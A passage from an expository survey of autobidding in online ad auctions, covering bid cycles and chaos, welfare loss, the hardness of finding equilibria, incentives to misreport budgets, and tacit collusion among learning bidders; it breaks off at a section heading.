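An autobidder raises its bids when it is beating its target and lowers them when it is missing it. The total slack over a period equals the change in the multiplier, so if the multiplier stays within bounds, the average slack shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer. An advertiser can therefore meet its target on average even if its bids never settle, and a monthly report might show nothing unusual.

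Suppose there are two bidders and two items, and each item is worth 2 to one bidder and 1 to the other. While their multipliers are similar, each bidder wins the item it values more and pays the other's multiplier for it. Its slack is 2 minus that price, so neither multiplier changes if both are 2. But if the multipliers are 2.1 and 1.9, the first bidder has a slack of 0.1 and raises its bids, while the second is overspending by 0.1 and lowers them. The gap keeps growing until the first bidder wins both items, which are worth 3 to it, and eventually pays 3 for them. The second wins nothing, and its multiplier settles at 1.

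The result is lopsided but stable. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two bidders always settle when there are many small items and the multipliers stay within bounds. The two multipliers trace a path on a plane, and in continuous time that path cannot cross itself, so it can keep moving forever only if it follows or approaches a loop. But when multipliers are above 1, raising a bidder's multiplier reduces that bidder's slack, because the extra items cost more than they are worth. Any region of starting points therefore shrinks over time. The region inside a loop would keep the same area, so no loop can exist.

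With three bidders the path is three-dimensional, and this argument fails. Suppose the bidders form a ring in which each wins its favourite item at a price set by the previous bidder. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and has to lower its own. That makes bidder 3's item cheaper, so bidder 3 raises its multiplier, which makes bidder 1's item more expensive. Bidder 1 then lowers its multiplier, and the same changes happen in the opposite direction. In simulations with slightly random values, the multipliers approached the same repeating cycle from several starting points.

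A ring of four bidders can settle in either of two ways, with alternate bidders having high multipliers and the rest low ones. With five bidders, the market cycles again, because an odd number can't alternate all the way round the ring. Nine bidders in three linked rings produced two oscillations that never line up exactly, so the multipliers never repeat the same path, though they are regular enough to predict.

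Markets of this kind can imitate computer circuits. Suppose an autobidder always wins one item. When its rivals bid low, that item is cheap, so the autobidder can spend the slack on a second, overpriced item, and its multiplier rises. If any rival bids high, the first item becomes expensive and the multiplier falls. The multiplier is thus high only if every rival's is low, which makes the autobidder a NOR gate, and any logic circuit can be built from NOR gates. Some circuits, such as a ring of three gates that each reverse the previous one, have no consistent answer, and the matching markets never settle. This helps explain why finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard.

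All of these examples use second-price auctions. When Paes Leme and colleagues mixed first-price and second-price rules in a market of two linked rings, bids settled once the winner's own bid made up more than about 15% of the price. In a pure first-price auction with many small items, every multiplier goes to 1 regardless of who is competing. A bidder with a multiplier of 1.2 pays 1.2 times the value of everything it wins, so it must lower its bids whatever its rivals do.

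The stability result covers bidders that only scale their values, not bidders that shade their bids, so it does not contradict the Overture evidence. Overture also charged advertisers their own bids, but its programs cut a bid whenever they could pay less for the same slot. A bidder that only scales its values never does this and often pays more than it needs to, which gives advertisers a reason to shade their bids instead.

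### From cycles to chaos

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail. Anagnostides and colleagues set out to show that autobidders can behave this way in continuous time, using the same equation as Paes Leme and colleagues. They built a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit with well-known chaotic behaviour.

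The circuit's state consists of two voltages and a current, which are represented in the market by three multipliers between 1.1 and 1.9. When one quantity in the circuit should push another down, the first quantity's autobidder sets the price of an item that the second's autobidder always wins. Raising the first autobidder's multiplier then raises that price and leaves the second with less slack.

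Some quantities in the circuit also push others up, which higher prices cannot do, so Anagnostides and colleagues added an autobidder whose multiplier stays close to 3 − *m*, where *m* is another autobidder's multiplier. When *m* rises, the added autobidder's multiplier falls, and so does the price it sets for a third bidder. The circuit also has a component whose current does not rise linearly with voltage. Many small items with carefully chosen reserve prices reproduce its response.

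They proved that such a market can imitate the circuit's equations as closely as desired. This does not by itself prove that the imitation is chaotic, since small errors in the equations can change the long-run path, so they relied on numerical evidence for chaos. In their simulation, the gap between two nearby paths grew at an average rate of 0.142 per unit of time, which does not correspond to any fixed number of hours. At that rate, the gap doubled about every five units, and an error of one part in 100 million would take roughly 130 units to become large. They also checked a geometric condition from an earlier proof that Chua's circuit is chaotic. It appeared to hold, but they did not carry out the error-controlled computation needed to make this step rigorous.

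Real software changes bids in steps, and then chaos needs only two bidders and two items. Suppose each bidder's favourite item is worth 1 to it and half as much to its rival. If both have the same multiplier *m*, each wins its favourite and pays *m*/2, which leaves a slack of 1 − *m*/2. A common way to update the multiplier is to multiply it by an exponential of the slack:

new *m* = *m* × exp(η(1 − *m*/2)).

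The step size η sets how strongly the autobidder reacts. The market is in equilibrium when *m* = 2, where each bidder pays what its item is worth. Both bidders start at *m* = 1 in the table.

| Step | η = 0.5 | η = 2.197 | η = 3.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 3.00 | 5.21 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 3.00 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 3.00 | 0.01 |
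| 6 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 1.98 | 3.00 | 4.12 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Near 2, each update corrects about η times the remaining gap, so the gap halves at each step when η = 0.5. When η is greater than 2, the swings around 2 grow, as they do in a single pacing loop that corrects by more than twice its error.

With η = 3.3, the multipliers follow no visible pattern, and starting both bidders at 1.001 instead of 1 changes the multiplier after 16 steps from 1.14 to 0.68. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when the step size is large enough (here, η of at least 3.22), some starting point returns to itself every three steps. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, the same rule then also has cycles of every other length and infinitely many starting points that never settle into a cycle.

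The averages are much steadier. In the η = 3.3 column, the first 16 multipliers average 2.00, so each bidder pays on average what its item is worth. This happens because the multiplier can stay within bounds only if its upward and downward corrections balance. But steady averages don't guarantee a good result. Anagnostides and colleagues also describe a single autobidder that faces only reserve prices and becomes chaotic under a slightly different update. At rest, it wins a value of 2 per round. With a step size of 3, the average value it wins falls to about 1.33, although it still meets its return target.

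The two-bidder update has the same form as the Ricker model, which describes how fish populations change from one generation to the next. The theorem that connects them requires a bidder's favourite item to be worth *k* times as much to it as to its rival, with *k* greater than 1, and here *k* is 2. Anagnostides and colleagues say the connection does not require symmetry, but in their example each bidder's price depends on its rival's multiplier, so the one-variable formula works only if both multipliers start equal.

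When the two multipliers differ, the higher bidder pays less than its rival and pulls further ahead. With η = 3.3 and starting points of 1.001 and 1, one multiplier is more than twice the other after seven steps. The bidder with the larger multiplier then wins both items, and the formula no longer applies. This form of chaos therefore provides little evidence about competition, because the two bidders behave exactly like one overreacting program.

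Two bidders can behave chaotically when their multipliers change in steps, but not when they change continuously. If both multipliers start at 1 and change continuously, they rise towards 2 more and more slowly and never pass it. In steps, they can jump straight from 1 to 5.21. The proof that rules out chaos for two bidders in continuous time relies on paths that cannot cross, so it does not apply to steps, which can jump across a path.

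Preventing the multiplier from falling below 1 removes the chaos in this example. An autobidder with only a return target never needs a lower multiplier. With this limit, the η = 3.3 column becomes 1, 5.21, 1, 5.21 and so on, so the bids still swing widely but predictably. The market built from Chua's circuit keeps every multiplier above 1, so the limit would not affect it.

### When bids do converge

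Bidders that maximise profit tend to settle more easily, at least in second-price auctions. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) studies mean-based learners, which are programs that mostly avoid bids with clearly worse average results in the past. After an initial period of trying out bids, these programs learn with high probability to bid their true values in a second-price auction. Their best bid there stays the same when rivals change their bids, unlike the best bid for autobidders with budgets or return targets.

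First-price auctions, where the best bid depends on rivals' bids, are harder even for profit-maximisers. The same paper proves convergence for two bidders whose values are spread evenly over a range. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies a broader class of programs that, in the long run, do about as well as the best fixed bid would have. These programs need not reach an equilibrium, and the price can stay well below the second-highest value. But if two mean-based learners do settle, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the other's value.

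*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) works out when mean-based learners with fixed values reach equilibrium. It also cites evidence that advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with mean-based learning. The model may therefore fit some real bidders, but that alone would not show that their bids had settled.

Some convergence results also cover autobidders. Balseiro and Gur proved that adaptive pacing settles when every bidder uses it, if spending responds to the multipliers regularly enough. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a 2023 convergence result by Liu and Shen for certain autobidders that take turns choosing the best response to each other.

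Afiouni and Kroer (2026) give the most detailed conditions in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, which studies bidders with budgets. They prove that bids settle at a single equilibrium if each bidder's spending depends more on its own multiplier than on all its rivals' multipliers combined.

For example, suppose an advertiser's only rival raises all its bids by 1%. The advertiser pays 1% more for each impression it still wins, but it also loses some close auctions. If those losses cut its spending by 0.6%, its spending rises by only 0.4% overall. Raising its own multiplier by 1% would increase its spending by 0.6%, so its own multiplier has the larger effect and the condition holds. Now suppose the advertiser values every impression far more than its rival does. When the rival raises its bids, the advertiser loses no auctions and its spending rises by the full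 1%. A small change in its own multiplier has no effect on its spending, so the condition fails.

Close competition helps bids settle. In a model where values vary randomly between impressions, Afiouni and Kroer showed that bids are sure to converge if each type of impression attracts enough advertisers with similar bids. Having many advertisers is not enough if they want different impressions. Afiouni and Kroer suggest that pacing may become unstable when one advertiser regularly wins by a wide margin and much lower bids set the price.

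The rings of Paes Leme and colleagues fit that description, because each winner values its item about twice as much as the bidder that sets the price does. The bidders in these rings have return targets rather than budgets, so the new condition does not strictly apply to them. But the same warning sign appears in both lines of work, and a platform could look for it in its own auction records.

### Has anyone seen chaos in a live market?

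None of these studies found chaos in live data from autobidders. Borgs and colleagues described "what appears to be chaotic cycling behavior" in real search auctions, but they were citing other researchers' observations of bidding cycles and did not test for chaos. The Overture and Baidu bids followed fairly regular cycles and predate today's autobidders.

In a live market, traffic, budgets and value predictions change all the time, and any of these changes can make bids erratic. Irregular bids alone therefore would not show that autobidders are destabilizing each other. The theoretical results rule out these other causes by assuming that values and the items on offer never change. A test in a live market would need a period when conditions barely changed, or enough data to separate the effects of changing conditions from the bidders' reactions to each other.

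Some of these results also require more specialized conditions than others. The three-bidder cycle needs only a ring of competitors and arises even if every adjustment is tiny, so something like it could plausibly occur in a real market. The imitation of Chua's circuit needs purpose-built items and helper bidders that react far faster than the others. Chaos with two bidders needs extreme reactions. With η = 3.3, an autobidder that pays half of what its item is worth raises its bids more than fivefold in a single update.

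## How much value is lost when autobidders compete?

Even when autobidders settle on stable bids, impressions can go to advertisers who have little use for them. In equilibrium, autobidders in second-price auctions can lose up to half of the value they could have created. Under some conditions, the same limit holds even if their bids never settle.

Suppose an airline and a shoe shop each want at least $1 of value for every dollar they spend, and two batches of impressions are on sale. The travel batch is worth $1 to the airline and nothing to the shop. The running batch is worth $1 to the shop and 1 cent to the airline. The airline has no rival for the travel batch and gets it for nothing, so it can spend $1 on other impressions and still meet its target. Its autobidder uses a multiplier of 101 and bids $1.01 for the running batch. The shop bids $1 and loses. In total, the airline pays $1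 for $1.01 of value, which meets its target. The shop can't outbid the airline, because it would have to pay $1.01 for something worth $1.

These multipliers form an autobidding equilibrium: every autobidder meets its constraints, and none can win more value by changing its own multiplier. The usual measure of the outcome is liquid welfare, the total value won, counting for each advertiser no more than it is able to pay. If the shop had a budget of 40 cents, for example, winning the running batch would add only 40 cents to liquid welfare. No budget limits the total here, so liquid welfare is $1.01. It would have been $2 if each batch had gone to the advertiser that values it more.

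The price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In this example it is 2/1.01, or about 1.98, and it gets closer to 2 as the running batch becomes less valuable to the airline. (Some papers turn the fraction over and call it one half.)

Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, use a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which an autobidder that still has slack must already be at the highest multiplier the platform allows. If that maximum is above 100, the wasteful outcome is the only equilibrium in the example.

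### Why the loss stops at half

Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2019 that the price of anarchy in second-price auctions is at most 2. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026), Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues call that result foundational but add that a factor of 2 is "hardly reassuring" in a market of this size.

The argument is short when advertisers have only return targets. Take any impression that goes to the wrong advertiser. The advertiser that values it most bid at least its full value, because an autobidder with only a return target has no reason to bid less. The winner pays the highest losing bid, so it pays at least as much as the impression was worth to the right advertiser. Adding up all the impressions gives

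welfare + revenue ≥ best possible welfare.

Every advertiser meets its target, so revenue can't exceed welfare. Welfare is therefore at least half the best possible. In the example, welfare is $1.01 and revenue is $1, so their sum is just over $2.

The argument still holds when advertisers have budgets. An advertiser with a tight budget may bid less than its full value, but in equilibrium it then spends the whole budget, which is the most it can contribute to liquid welfare.

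In *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the same inequality for shopping ads, where one retailer can win several slots on a page. They assume that each autobidder applies one multiplier to all its products, and they note that the standard search auction has no welfare guarantee without this assumption.

### What changes with other auction rules

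First-price rules remove the waste in the example if each autobidder uses a single multiplier, because every multiplier then settles at 1. The airline bids $1 for the travel batch and 1 cent for the running batch, which goes to the shop. Welfare rises to $2, but so does the seller's revenue, because the airline no longer gets the travel batch free. Li and Tang point out that this outcome is unique and easy to compute when advertisers have only return targets. They suggest that such advantages may help explain why Google moved part of AdSense, its ad service for publishers, to first-price auctions in November 2021.

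The waste returns if an autobidder can choose each bid separately. The airline can then bid almost nothing for the travel batch and spend the dollar it saves on the running batch. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) shows that first-price auctions between such autobidders can lose up to half of the value, or about 54% if some bidders maximise profit instead. When all bidders maximise profit, the loss is at most 13.5%, according to *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022).

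Large items cause a separate problem when advertisers have both budgets and return targets. Suppose ten advertisers each have $1 and value the same item at $10. Splitting the item ten ways produces $10 of liquid welfare, but giving it to one advertiser produces only $1. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) shows that this ratio can be as large as the number of bidders. The problem probably matters little for ordinary impressions, which cost a tiny fraction of a budget.

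Another option is to pick the winner at random when bids are close. If the airline's $1.01 bid beat the shop's $1 bid only half the time, the shop would get half of the running batch back. Random rules improve the guarantee in some settings, but according to Anagnostides and colleagues, nobody has found one that beats the factor of 2 in general.

Reserve prices reduce the slack that causes the waste. Suppose the platform estimates values well enough to set a floor at half of what each advertiser would pay. The airline then pays 50 cents for the travel batch and can't afford the running batch at $1. It could still take a running batch worth 50 cents to the shop, but that would lose only about a third of the possible $1.50. *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021) gives guarantees that improve in this way as the estimates become more accurate. The reserves also make advertisers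 pay more.

### A guarantee for bids that never settle

The proof above assumes an equilibrium, which some markets never reach. In *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that when every advertiser uses adaptive pacing, liquid welfare over the whole campaign is at least half of the best possible, minus an error. The error grows roughly with the square root of the number of auctions, so the error per auction shrinks towards zero.

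Their argument splits one advertiser's campaign into two kinds of period. While μ, the running sum of its spending errors, is zero, the advertiser bids its full value. If it loses, someone else pays at least that much, so the seller's revenue covers the lost value, as it does in equilibrium. While μ is above zero, the autobidder lowers its bids to save money. The errors in such a period must roughly cancel out by the time μ returns to zero, so the advertiser has spent about what it planned to, which is the most that liquid welfare could have counted for it. This holds whether μ was steady, cyclical or chaotic in between.

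*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to advertisers that also have a return target. Its autobidder keeps one multiplier for the budget and another for the target, and each records the slack in its constraint so far. Each multiplier gives a bid. The autobidder places the lower one, then updates both multipliers, and it never breaks either constraint. In simulations, welfare was high whether or not the multipliers settled.

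This autobidder may learn slowly. In a market with stable conditions, its shortfall against the best fixed multiplier is guaranteed to stay within a limit that grows with the number of auctions to the power 7/8. If there are sixteen times as many auctions, that limit rises about elevenfold. For some earlier methods it rises fourfold, but those methods have no guarantee for the market as a whole.

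Both welfare results assume that values come from the same distribution in every auction, which rules out daily traffic patterns. Lucier and colleagues also assume that all advertisers use the same algorithm, which is reasonable on a platform that supplies the autobidder but much less so on the open web. Gaitonde and colleagues have since extended their guarantee to mixtures of several related pacing methods.

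Gaitonde and colleagues give an example in which every autobidder does almost as well as it could have with the best fixed multiplier, yet the market can lose an arbitrarily large share of its welfare. The welfare guarantee therefore depends on how the pacing methods work, and testing each autobidder separately would not establish it.

A guarantee for the total also doesn't protect any single advertiser. In the earlier market where two bidders each value one item at 2 and the other at 1, an advertiser can win a value of 0, 2 or 3, depending on the equilibrium, while the total is always 3 or 4, well within the guarantee. In simulated markets, Li and Tang often found large differences between an advertiser's best and worst equilibrium. Fairly often, an advertiser won nothing in one equilibrium and a substantial value in another. These differences seemed to shrink as competition increased, but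 in large, realistic markets the results were sensitive to small changes in the estimated values.

Gaitonde and colleagues could not prove that all advertisers do well at once, so they tested this using data from about 2.4 million Bing auctions in April 2022. They simulated new bids for every campaign that took part in at least 1,000 auctions. When the number of second-price auctions quadrupled, a campaign's shortfall against its best fixed multiplier grew by a factor of about 2.2, so the average shortfall per auction fell by almost half. Total welfare differed by about 1% between the four pacing algorithms they compared.

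### Why good equilibria are hard to find

No known method can quickly compute a good equilibrium in every market that uses second-price auctions, and there are strong reasons to think that none exists. A platform therefore can't rely on computing such an equilibrium and steering its autobidders towards it.

Computer scientists describe part of the difficulty using PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it can take an impractically long time. Solving one is like following a one-way corridor through a vast maze where corridors never branch or merge. The corridor must end somewhere, but the end may be too far away to reach. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in PPAD quickly, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game.

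Li and Tang proved that finding an equilibrium in second-price auctions with return targets is PPAD-hard, even if each autobidder may miss its target by some small fixed percentage. Their proof, like the circuit markets described earlier, relies on one autobidder's bids setting another's prices. Autobidders are programs too, so if no program can find an equilibrium quickly in every market, they can't reliably reach one quickly by adjusting their bids.

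Exact equilibria can be even harder to find. With return targets, the equilibrium multipliers may be irrational numbers like √2, which no computer can write out in full. Huang, Liu and Yan (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* that finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as any problem in FIXP, a class that includes finding exact Nash equilibria of three-player games. This holds even if each item interests at most two bidders and each bidder wants at most four items.

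Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps only if "approximate" means that the multipliers nearly meet the conditions for equilibrium. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) discusses definitions that relax these conditions, for example by letting an autobidder slightly exceed its budget. According to Huang and colleagues, finding this kind of approximation for shopping ads is still PPAD-hard, but no harder than that. However, such multipliers can be far from any true equilibrium, and Huang and colleagues proved that finding multipliers close to a true equilibrium is essentially as hard as the exact problem.

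The best equilibrium can be hard to find even when another equilibrium is obvious. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a market has an equilibrium with even slightly more than half of the best possible welfare. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. They proved this by building a market with many copies of the airline example. Whether each "airline" has slack to waste depends on the price of its first item, which depends on the equilibrium the rest of the market reaches. It is also NP-hard to find even a rough approximation to the equilibrium with the highest revenue for the seller.

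These results concern the hardest possible markets, and ordinary ones may be much easier to solve. Huang and colleagues cite fast exact methods for shopping auctions with a fixed number of advertisers or slots. In first-price auctions where advertisers have budgets and each uses a single multiplier, the equilibrium is essentially unique and standard optimisation software can find it.

### When it pays to mislead one's own autobidder

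An advertiser's instructions affect its rivals' bids as well as its own, so it can sometimes win more by reporting a false budget or target. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example with two advertisers and four items in second-price auctions. We again call the advertisers the airline, whose true budget is 20, and the shop, whose true budget is 49.

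| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Value to the airline | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to the shop | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both report their true budgets, one equilibrium has multipliers of 0.7 for the airline and 0.91 for the shop. The airline wins items 1 and 2, which are worth 42.1 to it, and pays 19.11. If the airline instead reports a budget of 10, it wins the first three items, worth 72.1, and pays 10.

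The original split is no longer stable when the airline has a budget of 10, because the airline could keep it only by bidding so low that the shop could afford item 2 as well. In the new equilibrium, the airline bids its full values. Items 3 and 4 would then cost the shop 50, which is more than its budget, so it buys only item 4. As long as no multiplier exceeds 1, this is the only possible division of the items.

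The example overstates the benefit of lying, because the airline could also have won the first three items with an honest report. The false budget helps by ruling out the worse equilibrium. An advertiser would need to know a lot about its rivals to use this trick, and it could easily lose impressions if it chose the false budget badly.

Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that, if autobidders bid optimally, advertisers can gain by reporting a false budget or a false target cost per sale in both first-price and second-price auctions. In first-price auctions, advertisers do best to report truthfully if each autobidder must use a single multiplier, though an advertiser might still gain by splitting its campaign in two. The researchers also found that two advertisers have no incentive to lie when they value the impressions similarly enough to compete closely for all of them.

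Li and Tang found that an advertiser can sometimes win more value by demanding a higher return. In their example, the advertiser's autobidder lowers its bids to meet the stricter target. Two rivals that share items with it or with each other then lower their bids too. A fourth advertiser pays less for its items as a result and uses the slack to bid more elsewhere. This raises the two rivals' costs, and one of them gives up part of an item that the first advertiser wanted.

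Users can also gain by exaggerating their values to their bidding programs. In *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan simulated two learning programs that bid for users with values of 1 and 0.5 in repeated second-price auctions. The program with the lower value soon loses every time. All its bids then earn zero, so it doesn't learn to favor 0.5 and keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5. As a result, the winner pays only about 0.27 on average. A user whose true value is 0.4 would always lose if it reported that value to its program. By claiming a value of 1, it would always win and gain about 0.13 per auction, even though the other user values the item more. In first-price auctions for a single item, Kolumbus and Nisan found no gain from lying if the programs' bids settle.

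Many advertisers can't describe their real preferences because the platform asks only for a budget and perhaps a maximum bid. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) treats the choice of these settings as a game between advertisers in first-price auctions. If two advertisers set budgets but no maximum bids and compete for one batch of impressions, they share the batch in proportion to their budgets. Against a rival with a $1 budget, an advertiser gets 90% of the batch for $9, but needs $99 to get 99%. If the whole batch is worth $20 to the advertiser, a budget of $9 leaves a profit of $9, while a budget of $3.50 leaves about $12. An advertiser that cares about profit would therefore set the smaller budget even if it could afford the larger one.

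Such choices can reduce welfare, but the loss is limited. If an advertiser is winning far too little while prices are low, it gains by raising its budget. If prices are high, other advertisers must be paying a lot, and they receive at least as much value as they pay. Feng and colleagues used this argument to show that when no advertiser can gain by changing its settings, liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible. If advertisers randomise their choices or don't know each other's preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter.

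Budgets are essential to this result. If advertisers can set only a maximum bid, the best possible welfare can exceed the actual welfare by a factor proportional to the number of advertisers. A maximum bid limits the price of each click but not the total bill, so it gives little protection against unexpectedly high spending.

Some evidence suggests that advertisers would gain little in practice by misstating their values or budgets. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Conitzer and others tested first-price pacing with budgets on real auction data and found very little incentive to lie.

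## Do autobidders learn to keep prices low together?

In simulated first-price auctions, simple learning programs can end up bidding far below value without communicating. Nobody has shown that commercial autobidders do the same. Other learning programs bid competitively in similar simulations, and low prices can also have causes other than cooperation.

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors hold prices away from the competitive level without agreement or communication. Bidders in an ad auction are buyers, so unlike colluding sellers, they gain from keeping prices low. Most of the research uses programs that learn what to bid by trial and error, rather than autobidders that multiply estimated values by a multiplier.

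### How two simple learners end up bidding low

The most common method in these experiments is Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each bid it could make. It usually places the bid with the highest score, but sometimes tries another at random. After each auction, it updates the score of the bid it placed:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (gain + γ × highest current score).

The gain is the value minus the payment if the bidder wins the auction, and zero if it loses. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor γ sets how much future gains count.

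Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two such programs bid against each other up to a million times. Both programs valued every impression at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They learned only whether they won and what they gained. In theory, both should bid 0.95 under either pricing rule, because at any lower shared bid each could gain by bidding slightly more. In 1,000 repetitions with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, bids settled at 0.95 in second-price auctions but much lower in first-price auctions, where revenue averaged 0.24.

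Suppose both programs bid 0.30 under first-price rules. Each wins half the auctions and gains 0.70 per win, an average of 0.35 per auction. Eventually, one of them tries 0.35, wins every time and gains 0.65, so it switches to that bid. The other now wins nothing, so its score for 0.30 falls until it starts trying other bids.

If both programs settle on 0.35, they split the auctions again, but each now gains an average of only 0.325. Both still have fairly high scores for 0.30 from when they shared that price, so they sometimes go back to it. If both go back at about the same time, the low price returns. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the random tries continue indefinitely, the bids kept moving among several low levels.

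Under second-price rules, the first program might bid 0.80 and still pay only its rival's bid of 0.30. It gains nothing by lowering its bid, because 0.35 would earn it the same 0.70. The other program can then win only by bidding at least 0.80, so the two end up at a high price. Under first-price rules, a bid of 0.80 would earn only 0.20, so the program learns to outbid its rival by the smallest possible step.

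Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations:

- Second-price auctions might be easier to learn because one bid is best whatever the rival does. But the programs still bid competitively when the price included a small share of the winner's own bid, which removes this advantage.
- Random tries might find profitable bids more easily under second-price rules. Limiting the tries to one step up or down hardly changed the results.
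- Programs in second-price auctions might never discover low bids. When both started at 0.40 and experimented enough, second-price bids still rose to the competitive level, while first-price bids stayed low.

An artificial push towards lower bids did produce low prices under second-price rules, which supports their own explanation.

In the classic theory of tacit collusion, competitors cooperate because they expect punishment if they don't. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Q-learning programs that set sellers' prices and remember past prices learn to punish a rival's price cut and then return to the high price. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders can't do this, because they keep no record of past auctions. Their low bids look more like a shared learning error, since either program could nearly double its gain by raising its bid from 0.30 to 0.35.

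### What the low bids depend on

Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won removed most of the effect, and first-price bids rose to about 0.90. A program with this information can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its scores at once. When its rival moves to 0.35, it calculates that 0.30 would now earn nothing and lowers the score for that bid, so the programs no longer drift back to 0.30. Google began giving buyers this information when it moved its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

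Many commercial bidders probably have similar knowledge. A DSP that shades its bids already estimates its chance of winning at each possible bid, so it doesn't have to learn about each one separately. But Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that more information could also help more sophisticated programs collude. For example, programs that remember recent bids might learn to take turns winning.

More competition can stop bidders from keeping prices low together, but it doesn't always. With three learning bidders, low prices became harder to sustain at γ = 0.99 but returned at γ = 0.999. In another test, two learners faced a third bidder that bid randomly between 0 and 1. The learners would have done best by both bidding 0.50, but they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65.

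A reserve price of 0.20 raised the lowest prices but also helped the programs coordinate on bids just above it. Without a reserve, the programs rarely settle on the lowest bid, 0.05, because it almost never wins while the rival is still bidding at random. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added negative bids, which amount to sitting out, a bid of 0.05 won more often during the random phase and the programs settled on it more often. Bids below a reserve price also amount to sitting out, so they help bids just above the reserve in the same way.

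Rawat (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, varied many of these settings at random in three sets of 500 trials, with two, four or six bidders. In the first set, all bidders valued the item at 1 and used Q-learning. First-price rules lowered revenue by 0.09 on average. Average revenue across both rules was 0.87, which implies roughly 0.82 under first-price rules and 0.92 under second-price rules. This gap is much smaller than Banchio and Skrzypacz's, which was between 0.24 and 0.95, and suggests that their settings were unusually favourable to low bids.

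The seller's loss under first-price rules depended heavily on how the programs experimented. It was 0.14 when they chose experimental bids completely at random, but only 0.03 when they favoured bids with higher scores. Better information also reduced the loss, from 0.12 when programs updated only the score of the bid they had placed to 0.07 when they updated every bid's score.

In Rawat's second set of trials, where values varied between auctions and could depend partly on what rivals knew, the loss was 0.12. The third set replaced Q-learning with bandit algorithms, which also learn by trial and error but consider only the immediate gain. The loss rose to 0.21, and adding bidders increased it, whereas adding bidders had reduced it in the Q-learning trials.

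A large website can run a million ad auctions in about an hour. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website sold more than 25 million impressions a day in late 2021, even with only one ad per page. But any two advertisers compete in only some of these auctions, and their budgets and rivals may change before they have learned much. Among German petrol sellers that adopted pricing software, collusion seems to have taken a couple of years to emerge, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026).

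### Auctions with several slots

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024) simulated auctions for the ranked ads on search pages, using two kinds of bidding program. One was a Q-learner that remembered everyone's last bids. The other was a neural network trained to pick the bid that would have earned the most against those bids.

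The table compares the platform's revenue with what it would earn in a standard equilibrium, where no advertiser would prefer the slot above its own at the price paid for that slot. The better-informed Q-learners started with scores based on what each bid would earn against random rivals.

| Auction | Equilibrium | Q-learning | Better-informed Q-learning | Neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
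| 2 advertisers, 1 slot | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 advertisers, 4 slots | 96.0 | 98.1 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| 4 advertisers, 3 slots | 390.0 | 403.6 | 370.3 | 344.3 |
| 3 advertisers, 3 slots | 43.0 | 52.4 | 39.6 | 37.6 |

Revenue from the basic Q-learners was sometimes above the equilibrium level, but this seems to be because they had not finished learning. When Decarolis and colleagues let them learn over ten times as many auctions, average revenue fell below the equilibrium level in the three larger auctions too.

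With one slot, the auction is an ordinary second-price auction, yet Q-learning lowered revenue by about a third. One advertiser values a click at 2 and the other at 1. The lower-value advertiser bid only about 0.65 because, like the losing program in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, it never learned to bid more. Banchio and Skrzypacz's second-price result therefore depends partly on both bidders having the same value.

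Low revenue in the ranked auctions does not necessarily involve cooperation either. These auctions have many equilibria, some of which produce less revenue than the one in the table. In nearly all the neural-network runs, no advertiser could have gained by changing only its own bid.

The platform generally earned less in these auctions when the bidding programs had more information, whereas more information raised revenue in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions. A platform therefore can't assume that disclosing more about past bids will make its auctions more competitive.

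### When low ad bids help shoppers

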